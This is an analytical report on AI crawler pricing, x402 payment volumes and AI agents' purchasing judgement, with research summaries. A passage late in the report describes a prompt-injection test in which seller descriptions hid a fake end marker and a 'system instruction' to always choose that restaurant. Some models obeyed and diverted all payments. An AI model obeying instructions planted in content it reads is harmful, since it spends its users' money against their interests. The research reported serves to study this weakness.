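WotWP's *Can you charge AI bots for reading your site?* (2026) notes that nobody publishes what crawlers pay. Some asking prices are public, though most are examples from companies that sell the payment systems. Mohanadasan's *I Made My Website Charge AI Agents A Penny Per Page* (2026) gives the asking price of an actual website, a penny per page. At the upper end, the payment company xpay quotes a typical range for queries to a publisher's content.

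| Where | Price | What the figure represents |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare Pay Per Crawl | $0.001 per page | The lowest price a site can set |
| TollBit | $0.001 per page, $0.005 for sport | An example in its documentation |
| Mohanadasan's site | $0.01 per page | A price on a working site |
| Cloudflare Monetization Gateway | $0.01 per request to a premium section | An example in its announcement |
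| xpay | $0.03 to $0.50 per query | A seller's estimate |

A million fetches at Cloudflare's minimum would bring in $1,000, as Rijo calculates, before Cloudflare takes its undisclosed share.

Whether a cent is a good price depends partly on how much the site earns from a human visitor. Electe's *The “Pay Per Crawl” Revolution* uses $15 per 1,000 views as a typical advertising income, and xpay gives $10 to $40. Neither is an independent measurement, but $15 is a usable assumption. If each visitor reads one page, the site earns 1.5 cents per human visit, so a crawler that pays one cent seems to be worth two-thirds as much.

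The comparison changes once the number of visits comes in. TollBit counted one AI bot visit for every 31 human visits across its network in the last quarter of 2025, according to Digiday's *The Washington Post’s Arc XP adds TollBit to help publishers make money*. For a site with 31,000 human visits, that gives:

| | Visits | Income per visit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, from advertising | 31,000 | 1.5 cents | $465 |
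| AI bots at one cent, if all of them pay | 1,000 | 1 cent | $10 |
| AI bots at Cloudflare's minimum, if all of them pay | 1,000 | 0.1 cents | $1 |

At a cent a page, the bots would add about 2% to the site's advertising income. If AI answers took away a tenth of the human visits, the site would lose $46.50, and bots would have to pay nearly 5 cents a page to cover the loss. But bot traffic is growing. Two quarters earlier, TollBit had counted one bot visit for every 50 human ones.

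TollBit starts its price discussions from the same comparison. Panigrahi told Twipe that publishers start from the advertising income of a lost visit, and AI companies reply that they can't pay that much to everyone. A person might open one or two search results, but an AI system may read 20 pages for one answer, most of them on sites the person would never have visited. At 1.5 cents each, the 20 pages would cost 30 cents. If the sites instead shared the income from one lost visit, each would get less than a tenth of a cent, below Cloudflare's minimum. TollBit compromises by discounting the advertising rate.

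Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) objects to using lost visits as the benchmark, because publishers' work also helps train models and keep their answers accurate and current, and a price based on traffic leaves out most of that value. This is a good argument about what AI companies gain from publishing as a whole, but it does little to raise the price of one article, since a buyer that can get the same facts from another site loses little by declining to pay. Brookings also recommends that publishers bargain together, which would strengthen their position by leaving the buyer fewer alternatives.

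A publisher can also ask for too much if its price covers visits it would lose even by refusing the sale. When an AI system can answer from a rival's page, the publisher that refuses still loses the visitor, along with the payment and perhaps a citation. *Charging AI Bots Decides Which Agents Can Still Cite You* (Manic, 2026) raises the citation risk. For an exclusive story, refusing may well keep readers coming to the site, so the publisher should ask for at least the income it expects to lose by selling.

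### Different prices for different buyers

The same page can be worth more to one crawler than to another, even when one company runs both. At HardwareLuxx, OpenAI's training crawler sent 85% of its requests to news, while its search crawler sent 73% to reviews. Suppose a review is worth 2 cents for training and 10 cents for search. At a flat price of 10 cents, the publisher sells the review only to the search crawler and earns 10 cents, but if it sets a price for each crawler, it can sell to both and earn 12. Archer and colleagues suggest extending the LM Tree to set prices by crawler, starting with a separate group for each combination of category and crawler.

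Pay Per Crawl charges every paying crawler the same price, but TollBit lets publishers vary the rate. *Why the AI revolution needs tollbooths* (2025) describes separate TollBit prices for crawls that produce a summary and for displaying the full text. Electe reports that the full-text price is much higher, which makes sense because someone who has the whole article has little reason to visit the site.

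Prices that depend on how a page will be used are hard to enforce, however, because the publisher can't see what happens to the page after delivering it. If the publisher charges 2 cents for training and 10 cents for search, OpenAI could fetch the review with its training crawler and pass the copy to its search team.

When prices depend on the buyer's identity, the companies least able to afford the content may pay the most for it, because a large AI company can negotiate a discount while a small one pays the list price. A publisher could instead offer newcomers a lower rate, which would also bring in more buyers and make it less dependent on the largest. But dividing buyers into more groups leaves fewer sales in each group from which to learn the right price. Two companies accounted for 97% of the recorded requests, so HardwareLuxx would probably learn more by negotiating with both than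 by running thousands of price trials on everyone else.

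## How much are machines paying for content today?

Negotiated licences, pay-per-crawl charges and x402 payments involve very different sums, and most x402 payments probably don't go to publishers. Accounts of AI companies paying for content often add all three together.

| | Best published figure | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiated licences | More than $250 million over five years, for News Corp's contract with OpenAI | Covers one contract, and part of it is credit for OpenAI's products |
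| Pay-per-crawl | None | Cloudflare counts refusals, not sales |
| x402 | Between $187,861 and $20.3 million over 280 days on Base | Doesn't separate articles from other purchases |

The News Corp figure dates from May 2024 and comes from The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns. The Journal also reported in 2025 that Amazon would pay The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. Reddit told investors before its 2024 stock listing that it had signed data licences worth $203 million in total, with terms of two to three years.

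These are unusually large sellers, so their contracts are a poor guide to what a local newspaper could get. They also don't translate into a price per page, because the annual fee is the same however many pages the buyer fetches. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with book authors doesn't belong in the total, since it compensates them for pirated copies and doesn't license future use.

### A 402 response is not a sale

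Pay Per Crawl was still in closed beta in early December 2026, and WotWP found no published figure for what crawlers pay. People instead cite Cloudflare's count of 402 responses, which exceeded a billion a day in 2025. A 402 response earns nothing by itself, though a billion sales at a cent each would bring in $10 million a day. The crypto research firm Four Pillars says that bots largely ignored these responses because there was no standard way to pay.

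A 402 shows that a bot requested a page, but not that its operator would pay even a tenth of a cent for it. The number of 402s also depends on how persistent the bots are, since a bot that requests the same page a thousand times adds a thousand to the count. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has described bots that stopped crawling when it asked them to pay. When such bots leave, the site saves the cost of serving them and the count of 402s falls, but the site earns nothing.

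### Two trials at a penny a page

*I Made My Website Charge AI Crawlers with HTTP 402* describes how bykamo, a developer in Kyoto, charged crawlers one cent an article in real USDC for 30 days in May and June. The site received 5,811 crawler requests, five of which led to payments, for a total of about 5 cents.

Four of the payments were attributed to GPTBot and one to ClaudeBot, but bykamo identified crawlers by their user-agent strings, so someone testing the paywall could have made the payments. The overall payment rate was 0.086%, lowered slightly by more than 2,400 requests for robots.txt or the site map. Five payments would still be only 0.3% of the 1,633 requests for articles.

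Mohanadasan ran a similar trial, in which he watched Claude pay for a page, and he presents it as an alternative to Google's pilot payments. In *Cobrar a la IA por contenido*, Blanco (2026) reports that five payments arrived on September 15, 2026. All five came from Mohanadasan's own agents, and no outside crawler paid. One of the five came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on his computer with a wallet he had set up for it.

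He also earned nothing. The site's explanatory page, *Pay per crawl, live*, gives the price as $0.01 in USDC on Base Sepolia, a test network whose tokens have no monetary value. The trial is good evidence that the payment process works from start to finish, and the buying script stopped before signing anything when a page cost more than its limit of 5 cents a request. But the trial doesn't measure demand, because the seller was also the buyer.

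### Counting x402 payments on Base

x402 payments are easier to count because they appear on a public ledger. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined 280 days on Base, from September 17, 2025 to June 23, 2026. They found 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million, and then tried to work out how many of these went from one independent party to another.

The total depends on which transfers are counted as x402 payments. The HTTP 402 exchange happens between the buyer's software and the seller's server, so the ledger records only a signed USDC transfer, and people also use those for other purposes. Base recorded 140.3 million such transfers in the period, worth $772 million. Ling and colleagues kept only those submitted by 30 known x402 facilitators. This removed less than 3% of the transfers but 94% of the value, because a few very large transfers made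 up most of the value. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* when they tried to attribute x402 payments to registered AI agents.

The ledger lists the facilitator as the sender of each transaction. To find the actual payer, Ling and colleagues looked up which wallet had signed the authorisation and checked that the money had left it.

One operator can control thousands of wallets, so the researchers also had to group linked wallets. They looked for wallets with the same funder, which had often sent each one an identical amount, and for batches of addresses with matching character patterns that were unlikely to arise by chance. They did not count a shared cryptocurrency exchange as a link, since many unrelated people withdraw money from the same exchange.

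Some common signs of fake trading don't help here, because an honest agent that pays a tenth of a cent per request also makes thousands of identical payments at regular intervals. Ling and colleagues therefore traced where the buyers' money came from and where the sellers sent it, to see whether it ever reached anyone outside the group.

For example, the largest recipient, which advertises itself as lnpay, received 31.6 million payments in its main wallet, 23% of all the payments in the study. They came from 337 wallets that a single funder had given $40 or $50 each. The main wallet took in $415,765 and sent 98% of it back to the funder. The remaining $6,917 is about two hundredths of a cent per payment.

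Ling and colleagues sorted all the payments into three classes:

| Class | What the ledger shows | Share of payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet paid itself, or the money never left a closed group | 21.2% | $23.9 million |
| Internal | The buyer and seller belong to the same group of linked wallets, but some money leaves the group | 63.8% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed | The researchers found no link between the buyer and the seller | 15.0% | $12.8 million |

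Three wallets account for most of the fictitious payments. They paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025, then all stopped within two seconds of each other.

Internal payments may still reflect purchases by real customers. A company that manages wallets for its customers' agents might fund them all from one account, which would make the agents' purchases from that company look internal. Ling and colleagues make no claim about the intentions or off-ledger business of operators such as lnpay. But the payments can't be read as evidence of millions of independent purchases, any more than a bank's transfers between its own accounts can.

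The grouping is uncertain, but the fictitious and internal classes still make up most payments even if the researchers count every group they identified by only one sign as genuine. The two classes' combined share then falls from 85% of payments to 72%.

### Between $187,861 and $20.3 million

Ling and colleagues estimate the value of independent trade at between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The upper figure includes everything they couldn't prove fictitious. Excluding the internal payments lowers it to $12.8 million.

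The lower figure is the part of the unattributed money that reached sellers in Coinbase's public catalogue of x402 services. The rest went to wallets that the researchers couldn't identify. Some may belong to private services with real customers, and others to people moving their own money around.

Neither limit is certain. The $187,861 may include some fake sales, because a catalogue seller could have bought from itself through wallets that the researchers failed to link. Any genuine sales by services outside the catalogue would raise the figure.

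The researchers also trained several models on hand-labelled wallets. A majority of the models judged that 88% of the payers in the unattributed class behaved like manufactured ones. This is only weak evidence that the true value is nearer the lower end, because honest agents can behave much like fake ones, and the people who labelled the wallets may also have mistaken honest agents for fake ones.

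The catalogue makes the market look much bigger than it is. It listed 25,163 paid resources on Base, but these came from only 811 sellers, counted by payment address. Two sellers supplied 77% of the listings and together earned about $2,234. Of the 811 sellers, 624 had received at least one payment and 249 had earned $10 or more. The median seller among those 624 had earned $3.96 in total. When the researchers sent one request to each of the catalogue's 910 hosts, only 474 returned a working 402 response.

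The timing of payments is some evidence that catalogue services have real customers. Wallets that pay these services tend to be active at certain times of day, as people are, while wallets in the fictitious class pay at a steady rate around the clock.

### Why a high count costs so little

An operator that pays itself gets its money back, and the facilitator covers the network fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that the fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about $356,000, with a plausible range of $96,000 to $554,000. Most of the fees were for payments among linked wallets.

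Operators can also benefit from a high payment count. The public index x402scan ranks services by their number of payments, so a seller can climb the rankings without finding any customers. Promoters of several crypto tokens also point to x402 activity.

The growth in late 2025 fits this explanation. From October to December, the number of paying wallets fell from 175,234 to 46,791, but the average number of payments per wallet rose from 23 to 920. Demand from new customers would normally have increased the number of wallets.

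On January 1, 2026, the largest facilitator began charging a fee for each payment, and the number of daily payments dropped by about 684,000. Several groups of wallets were winding down that month, so Ling and colleagues can't say how much of the drop the fee caused. Adams (2026) reports in *Is there an agentic payments bubble?* that x402 volume fell by 93% in 2026 and suggests that the technology is developing faster than demand. The fall is poor evidence for this if much of the lost volume never reflected demand, though the suggestion may well be right.

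### Why other totals differ

Visa published a lower total with Artemis, a blockchain data company. They counted $15.0 million in 109.6 million payments between May 2025 and April 21, 2026, after removing the fake trading and tests they could identify. Visa paid for the research and has its own agent payment products. Visa describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, but the totals give an average of about 14 cents.

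Vaughn reports that Artemis considers about half of x402 payments artificial, either because one wallet is both buyer and seller or because the seller's money cycles back. The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* also covers the joint analysis. It gives a higher adjusted total and attributes roughly 90% of the spending to about 4,000 wallets.

*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that trade on their own account, has more recent data, from August 2026. The researchers found 11.6 million payments on Base in 30 days, worth $639,049 in total. They describe an active market of frequent, small purchases, but their method does not filter out fake trading. They also counted 84,314 sellers, up from 811 listed in the catalogue two months earlier, and only 16,892 buyers, which would be an unusual ratio in an ordinary market.

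Two blockchain analytics companies, TRM Labs and Chainalysis, have published broader totals. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) gives TRM Labs' count for Base, Solana and Polygon, and says that most of the volume doesn't come from agents. Chainalysis counted more than 138 million payments on Base, according to *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026). The Chinese-language summary in FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) gives Chainalysis's total for all networks.

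| Source | Networks | Period | Payments | Value | Fake trading removed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues, all payments | Base | September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | No |
| Ling and colleagues, upper limit | Base | September 2025 to June 2026 | 107.7 million | $20.3 million | Only what is provably fictitious |
| Visa | Mostly Base, Solana and Polygon | May 2025 to April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | Yes, where identified |
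| Jin and colleagues | Base | 30 days to August 2026 | 11.6 million | $0.64 million | No |
| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon | Published September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | Not in this total |
| FintecDaily, citing Chainalysis | Base, Solana and others | To September 2026 | More than 165 million | More than $50 million | Not stated |

The period each source covers makes a big difference because the payments came in bursts. Ling and colleagues found that 107 million of the 136.7 million payments in their data occurred in November and December 2025. Visa's figures cover those two months, but the figures from Jin and colleagues don't.

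A single customer can also make most of a month's payments. Ling and colleagues traced a jump of about 395,000 payments a day in June 2026 to one buyer paying one seller. Jin and colleagues' later count averages 388,000 payments a day. If the same buyer kept paying that seller at the same rate, those payments could make up almost the entire count.

Counting more networks also raises the totals. Ling and colleagues made a rougher count for Solana, where x402 payments are harder to identify, and found another 49.5 million payments worth $9.0 million. Together with the payments on Base, these total $53.2 million, close to Hodge's figure. The raw value is therefore fairly well established, and the main disagreement is over how much of it to exclude.

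Payment counts are harder to reconcile. Chainalysis counted about 138 million payments on Base by September, but Ling and colleagues had already found 136.7 million by late June, and Jin and colleagues found another 11.6 million in about a month. The three teams must be defining x402 payments differently.

The tracker x402intel's *What is the latest verifiable floor for x402 settlement activity?* (2026) gives a more recent minimum of $32,900 in payments on Base to catalogued sellers in the 30 days to October 12. Ling and colleagues' lower figure is equivalent to about $20,100 per 30 days. Sales by known services may have grown, but the two studies' different methods and lists of sellers could explain the whole difference.

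### What the money buys

Most x402 buyers seem to be paying for computing and data. According to FintecDaily, Chainalysis found that the largest category was inference (running an AI model), followed by data and search services. Some of these services may draw on publishers' work, but a payment to a search service doesn't necessarily reach the sites it searches.

None of the measurements includes a separate total for articles. Ling and colleagues traced $187,861 to catalogue sellers. Even if all of it had been spent on articles at a cent each, it would have covered only about 67,000 articles a day.

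## How well do agents judge what is worth buying?

An agent should buy a page when the expected improvement in its answer is worth more than the price. Suppose a user asks whether a harbour will be open on Saturday, and a correct answer is worth $2 because it could save a wasted drive. The agent would be right 60% of the time using what it already knows, and 90% of the time if it bought the harbour authority's official notice for 10 cents. The extra 30 percentage points are worth 60 cents, so the agent should buy the notice.

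Now suppose a sailing club posts the same dates for free, and its page alone gives the agent an 88% chance of answering correctly. The official notice would then add only 2 points, worth 4 cents, so the agent shouldn't buy it. If the user were about to pay for a crane and a correct answer were worth $10, those 2 points would be worth 20 cents, and the agent should buy the notice.

The agent should buy a page if *V* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) > *c*, where *V* is the value of a correct answer, *p*₀ is the chance of being right without the page, *p*₁ is the chance of being right with it, and *c* is the price plus the computing cost of reading it. The agent has to estimate *p*₁ before seeing the page.

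Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, tested how well seven models make this kind of estimate for web searches. Each model answered the same questions without searching, with a required search, and when free to choose whether to search. On one set of 500 questions, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 out of 1 without searching and 0.86 when it always searched. When it chose for itself, it searched on 32% of the questions and still scored 0.85. With hindsight, the best choices would have been to search on 39% of the questions, for a score of 0.94. GPT-5.5 made roughly the right number of searches, but often for the wrong questions. No real agent could reach 0.94, because the hindsight score also includes gains from lucky runs.

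Extra information can also make answers worse. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, answered 150 of the questions well without searching, and searching worsened 32% of those answers. A bad purchase can therefore both waste money and lower the quality of the answer.

The researchers also trained small classifiers on the models' internal states. One predicted whether a model needed help, usually more accurately than the model did. The classifiers that predicted whether a search would help were much less reliable. A model's need depends only on the model and the question, but the benefit also depends on what the search returns.

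### Arrow's difficulty

Buyers don't know what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no reason to pay. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this paradox in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). He noted that the problem would disappear if the seller could fully control how the information is used, but such control is always incomplete. Buyers may therefore rely on what the same kind of information has been worth in the past.

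When agents pay a price based on average value, publishers can end up withdrawing their best pages. Suppose half of all port reports are worth 20 cents to an agent and half are worth 2 cents. If the agent can't tell them apart, it should pay at most the average, 11 cents. A publisher that would lose 15 cents of other income by selling a good report will withdraw it, and the average value of the remaining reports falls. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes the same process in markets where sellers hide the content until the buyer pays.

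A preview helps a buyer judge content, but a summary that contains the answer leaves little reason to pay. Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues tested a solution in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024), using a simulated market for passages from 725 research papers. The buying agent reads the full passage, decides whether to pay, and forgets the passage if it declines. GPT-4 bought only the passage that answered the question about 17% more often than an agent that saw only titles.

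The seller must trust that the agent forgets what it inspected. In the simulation, the marketplace controlled the agents' memory, but on the open web an agent usually runs on the buyer's or an AI company's computers, where the seller can't check. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) extends the idea by letting the inspecting model buy further information to help it decide. That could help with an expensive report, but for a one-cent page the inspection would probably cost more than a wrong decision.

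Judging sites by reputation takes less work, because the agent only has to remember which ones were useful before, but it favours established names. *Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents treat big suppliers as low-risk, at the expense of small specialised ones. It proposes a protocol that would let an agent test data against its question before paying, without seeing the data.

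Refunds move the risk to the seller. A third party could hold the payment until the agent has checked the page, but an agent that rejects a page has still read it. A marketplace could refuse refunds to buyers who claim too many, but this works only if they can't easily come back under a new name.

### EcoAgent-Bench puts a price on each step

Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *EcoAgent-Bench*, tested whether agents spend more only when they need to. The researchers, who work at the software company Atlassian, adapted 304 tasks from existing sets of questions. They gave the agent a budget and a price list in made-up units:

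| Action | Price |
|---|---|
| Keyword search of local documents | 18 |
| Reading a document | 22 |
| Broader web search | 70 |
| Deep research agent | 260 |
| Asking a human | 520 |

Some questions needed the deep research agent, and others needed only an ordinary search. Another group tested whether the agent would choose a cheap or an expensive model. Ten questions had no answer, so the agent should look at the evidence and stop. To succeed, an agent had to consult the evidence where the task required it, respond correctly and stay within budget. Claude Sonnet succeeded on 24.0% of the tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 17.4% and GPT-5.4 on 3.9%.

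Sonnet and Gemini often overspent, while GPT-5.4 spent too little. On the 72 questions that a cheap search could answer, Sonnet exceeded the budget 74% of the time and Gemini 99%. On the 115 questions that required deep research, GPT-5.4 never bought any and gave up on 45 of them.

The researchers then varied the budget. Solving a deep-research question cost about 322 units. GPT-5.4 bought the research on none of the 115 questions with a budget of 202, on one with 370, and on three with 644. On the 72 easier questions, a larger budget raised every model's average spending:

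| Model | Budget of 90 | Budget of 240 | Budget of 480 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34 | 62 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet | 122 | 161 | 191 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 116 | 191 | 248 |

At the smallest budget, Sonnet and Gemini spent more on average than they were allowed. At the largest, Gemini bought deep research on 19% of these questions, although the ordinary search results already contained the answer. Enforcing the budget would prevent overspending, but it wouldn't help the agent choose what to buy.

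Overall accuracy can hide this kind of waste. A script that always bought deep research, and received the correct answer once it had paid, succeeded on 76% of all tasks but only 12% of those in the groups that rewarded saving.

The prices are artificial, and each model attempted each task only once in the main test. The researchers also ran newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, inside coding tools. Opus did best, getting 65% of tasks right, but they couldn't record which priced actions these agents chose. The benchmark is good evidence that three models spent badly, but it gives little indication of how well the strongest models of late 2026 would spend.

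### More money, similar answers

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Knowledge Is Not Free*, ran a similar test with two small open models. Evidence cost 0, 1 or 4 units, depending on how hard its source would be to access, and each question had a budget of 20. On general-knowledge questions, Qwen3-8B spent an average of 0.5 units and Llama 3.1 8B spent 13.5, but they scored about the same, 50 and 47 out of 100. The free sources were often good enough, as the sailing club's page was.

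The models had a better reason to spend on medical questions, since the expensive evidence included medical textbooks. Qwen spent 5 units and scored 68, while Llama spent 18 and scored 60. When the researchers raised the budget to 30, Llama again used most of it, spending 27, and its score fell to 56. Each test had only 100 questions, so the differences in score may be due to chance, but the differences in spending are too large to dismiss.

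*AllocBench* (2026) cites two other experiments with similar results. In one, allowing web-search agents more tool calls did not improve their performance. In the other, even leading models were too optimistic about their remaining budgets.

### A proposal to sell product information

*Paying to Know* (Ventirozos and Shardlow, 2026) proposes a market in which shopping agents pay for verified facts about products. Sellers would list basic facts for free and charge for the rest, and independent laboratories and reviewers could also sell evidence. Reviewers would stake their reputation and would lose standing and income if their claims turned out to be wrong.

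The main example is an agent looking for a used car under £9,000. It pays 25p for a summary of the service history, then £1.50 for invoices and diagnostic codes. It also pays other companies small fees to check for theft, unpaid finance or a past write-off. If the car still looks good, it puts perhaps £20 towards an independent inspection. It stops as soon as it finds a serious problem, so it might spend only 25p before rejecting a bad car.

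For a replacement engine belt costing £15 to £35, the agent would spend only a few pence on evidence. It might pay 3p for the supplier's record of returns and disputes, and a fraction of a penny to confirm that the belt fits. In both cases the agent buys cheap evidence first and limits its spending according to what a mistake would cost.

Ventirozos and Shardlow present this as a vision, with illustrative prices and no experiment. They acknowledge that sellers might collude or withhold bad news. An agent could treat a missing service history as a warning, but only if honest sellers normally offer one. They also suggest that a series of small payments would show the seller that a buyer is serious. That could save both sides time, but could weaken the buyer's position when negotiating the car's price.

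### A simulated market of buyers and sellers

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), mostly at Microsoft, simulated a market in which agents acted for both customers and restaurants. Customers wanted particular dishes and features such as parking, which a restaurant might or might not offer. In the larger version, 100 customer agents dealt with 300 restaurant agents. Each customer agent searched, asked questions, received offers and paid for one. An order was worth twice its average price to the customer if it met every requirement, and nothing if it missed any.

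GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when they were given the three best-matching restaurants. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when the search returned more results. As the list grew from 3 to 100 results, the customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning, so it can probably do better than this. Most models contacted only a few restaurants, however many they found.

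The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it 60 to 100% of the time depending on the model and the market. They almost never chose the third. A restaurant gained more by replying quickly than by improving its offer. If agents buy information the same way, they may take the first adequate page and miss a cheaper or better one.

### Sellers who write for the agent

Sellers can also change an agent's choice by adding one sentence to a product description. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured this effect in money. They showed a model two products with the same price, ratings and specifications, and added a sentence to one description. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The study ran 113,472 trials with headphones and coffee machines.

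For headphones, these were the price premiums that each sentence could offset:

| Sentence in the description | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9% | 1.8% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." (the rival's said that 1 in 10 returns it) | 22.3% | 7.6% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% | None |

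The best-seller claim was worth about $17 to the seller of $130 headphones when GPT-4o was choosing. Giving weight to such claims may be rational, because a product that experts recommend may be better. But the agent had no way to check the claim, so a dishonest seller could use it too. Being swayed by the third sentence is a clearer mistake, since both descriptions give the same return rate.

The premium can be small even when the sentence affected a model's choice. Claude Sonnet also preferred the product that experts recommended, but it was so sensitive to price that a small increase made it choose a different product. Buecheler and colleagues published the study in October 2026, but GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may respond differently.

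Bansal and colleagues tested how agents respond to dishonest sellers. Some restaurants made up awards or customers, and others hid commands in their descriptions. One description included a fake end marker followed by a "system instruction" that agents must always choose that restaurant. Another faked an emergency, claiming that rivals had *E. coli* outbreaks or were under investigation for fraud. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tricks. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them but fell for the fake emergency in the restaurant market. With GPT-4o and two small open models, the hidden commands often diverted every payment to the dishonest seller.

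These tricks also work outside simulations. Buecheler and colleagues cite research in which specially written web pages made deployed AI search assistants promote one seller's products and discredit competing ones. As more sellers used the method, the assistants recommended all of their products less often, but each seller still had a reason to continue.

A seller can also post many copies of the same offer. If an agent picks at random among eleven equivalent pages and one seller owns ten of them, that seller will make ten out of eleven sales on average. Copies also lengthen the list, and agents in the Magentic Marketplace made worse choices from longer lists. The x402 catalogue is already somewhat similar, since two sellers' listings dominate it.

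An agent may buy the same information twice. Rahaman and colleagues offered models two rewordings of one passage at the same price. GPT-4 chose sensibly, but GPT-3.5 often bought both unless the prompt made it write a debate between a character who wanted the best information and one who wanted to save money. When one copy cost more, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 sometimes chose the more expensive one. These models are old, and ordinary software can fairly easily remove duplicates if it has access to the text before paying.

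When two offers are nearly the same, their order affects which one an agent chooses. In Buecheler and colleagues' study, GPT-4o chose the first product about 65% of the time when the added sentence made little difference. Whoever orders the list, such as a search service or a marketplace, therefore influences the purchase without changing either description.

### Whose interest does the choice serve?

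In the calculation at the start of this section, the person who benefits from a better answer also pays for it. Many people instead pay an AI company a flat subscription, and the company pays for the sources. The harbour notice would be worth 60 cents to the user, but the company would pay 10 cents for it and earn nothing extra that month. If a user asked 300 such questions in a month, the notices would cost $30, more than a $20 subscription brings in. The company therefore has a reason to use the free page even when the paid one is clearly worth its price to the user.

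The incentive reverses if the user pays for each source and the company takes a commission, because the company would then earn more when its agent buys pages the user doesn't need. Szabo's old objection to intelligent agents applies in both cases, because someone other than the customer programs the agent. It is especially hard for users to notice when an agent buys too little, because they see the answer but not the sources it declined to buy.

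There is little direct evidence on how AI companies handle this conflict. Bansal and colleagues told their agents to get the best result for the customer, so the losses they measured came from mistakes rather than conflicting interests. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) studies a related problem, in which one model both answers a shopper's questions and chooses which products to highlight. It warns that a company could use the shopper's trust to steer them towards products with higher margins, but doesn't cover payments for sources.

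A publisher could test whether an assistant buys too little by varying its prices at random and recording which pages the assistant uses. Dropping the more expensive pages would not be enough evidence, since a careful buyer should also respond to price. The publisher would also need to check whether the answers got worse, and whether better answers would have been worth more to users than the price of the pages.

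## How much spending authority should an agent hold?

An agent that judges pages badly can still lose no more money than its owner lets it spend. The owner sets that limit before the agent buys anything, and one number doesn't describe it well. For an agent that researches a sailing trip, the full set of limits might be:

| Limit | Example | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Total allowance | $10 for the trip | A long run of small losses |
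| Maximum per payment | 5 cents | One absurd price |
| Rate | 200 payments an hour | A fault that spends everything before anyone notices |
| Permitted sellers | Harbour authorities, weather services and chart publishers | Payments to strangers |
| Permitted purposes | Pages about this trip | Purchases for some other task |
| Expiry | Sunday evening | Someone finding and using the wallet months later |
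| Delegation | Up to $2, to one other agent | Authority spreading to agents the owner has never heard of |

### Why a cap on each payment is not enough

Suppose a fault makes the agent buy one-cent pages at 1,000 an hour, and nobody notices for eight hours. It spends $80 on 8,000 pages, even though every payment is below the five-cent cap. A $10 allowance would have stopped it after one hour. Adding the limit of 200 payments an hour wouldn't reduce the $10 loss, but the allowance would last five hours instead of one, giving the owner more time to step in.

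The most an agent can lose is its allowance or the maximum payment × the payments per hour × the hours until someone notices, whichever is smaller. With no allowance or rate limit, the agent here could lose $400, because sellers could raise their prices to five cents without exceeding the maximum payment.

An agent with a renewable allowance can spend more than the stated amount before anyone notices a fault. If the allowance is $10 a day, a fault that starts an hour before midnight can spend $20 in two hours, and one that goes unnoticed for a month can spend $300. Separate budgets for each seller can also let total spending grow. Dakota, a payments company, explains in its documentation that each new payee brings a new budget, which raises the agent's total even if nobody changes an amount. Dakota therefore refuses to add a payee unless the spending rule also has an overall limit.

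The right allowance depends on the task. If a typical task takes 40 one-cent pages and a difficult one takes 150, then $2 covers either and $10 is much more than the agent needs. Wu, Gong and colleagues found that models spent more on the same easy questions when they had larger budgets, which is another reason to keep the allowance close to the expected need. But an agent that runs out of money halfway through a task may have spent it without producing anything useful.

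### When is it worth asking a person?

An owner could also require the agent to ask before each payment. If a person takes 20 seconds to read and answer a request, and their time is worth $30 an hour, each request costs about 17 cents. For a one-cent page, that is more than asking could save, because blocking a mistaken purchase saves only one cent. Approving all 8,000 pages in the example above would take about 44 hours and cost $1,333, to protect $80 of spending.

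Asking pays when the expected loss it avoids is greater than its cost:

*m* × *d* × *L* > *A*

Here *m* is the chance that the purchase is a mistake, *d* is the chance that the person would catch it, *L* is the loss if nobody does, and *A* is the cost of asking. If 5% of purchases are mistakes and people catch 80% of them, a request that costs 17 cents is worth making when the potential loss is more than about $4. A stricter version would also subtract the value of good purchases that the person wrongly refuses.

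Ordinary shopping purchases are far above that threshold. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) reports that Meta told investors purchases through its Muse agent averaged more than $200. With the same error rates, approval of a $200 purchase would avoid an expected loss of $8, which is more than the $2.50 value of even five minutes of attention.

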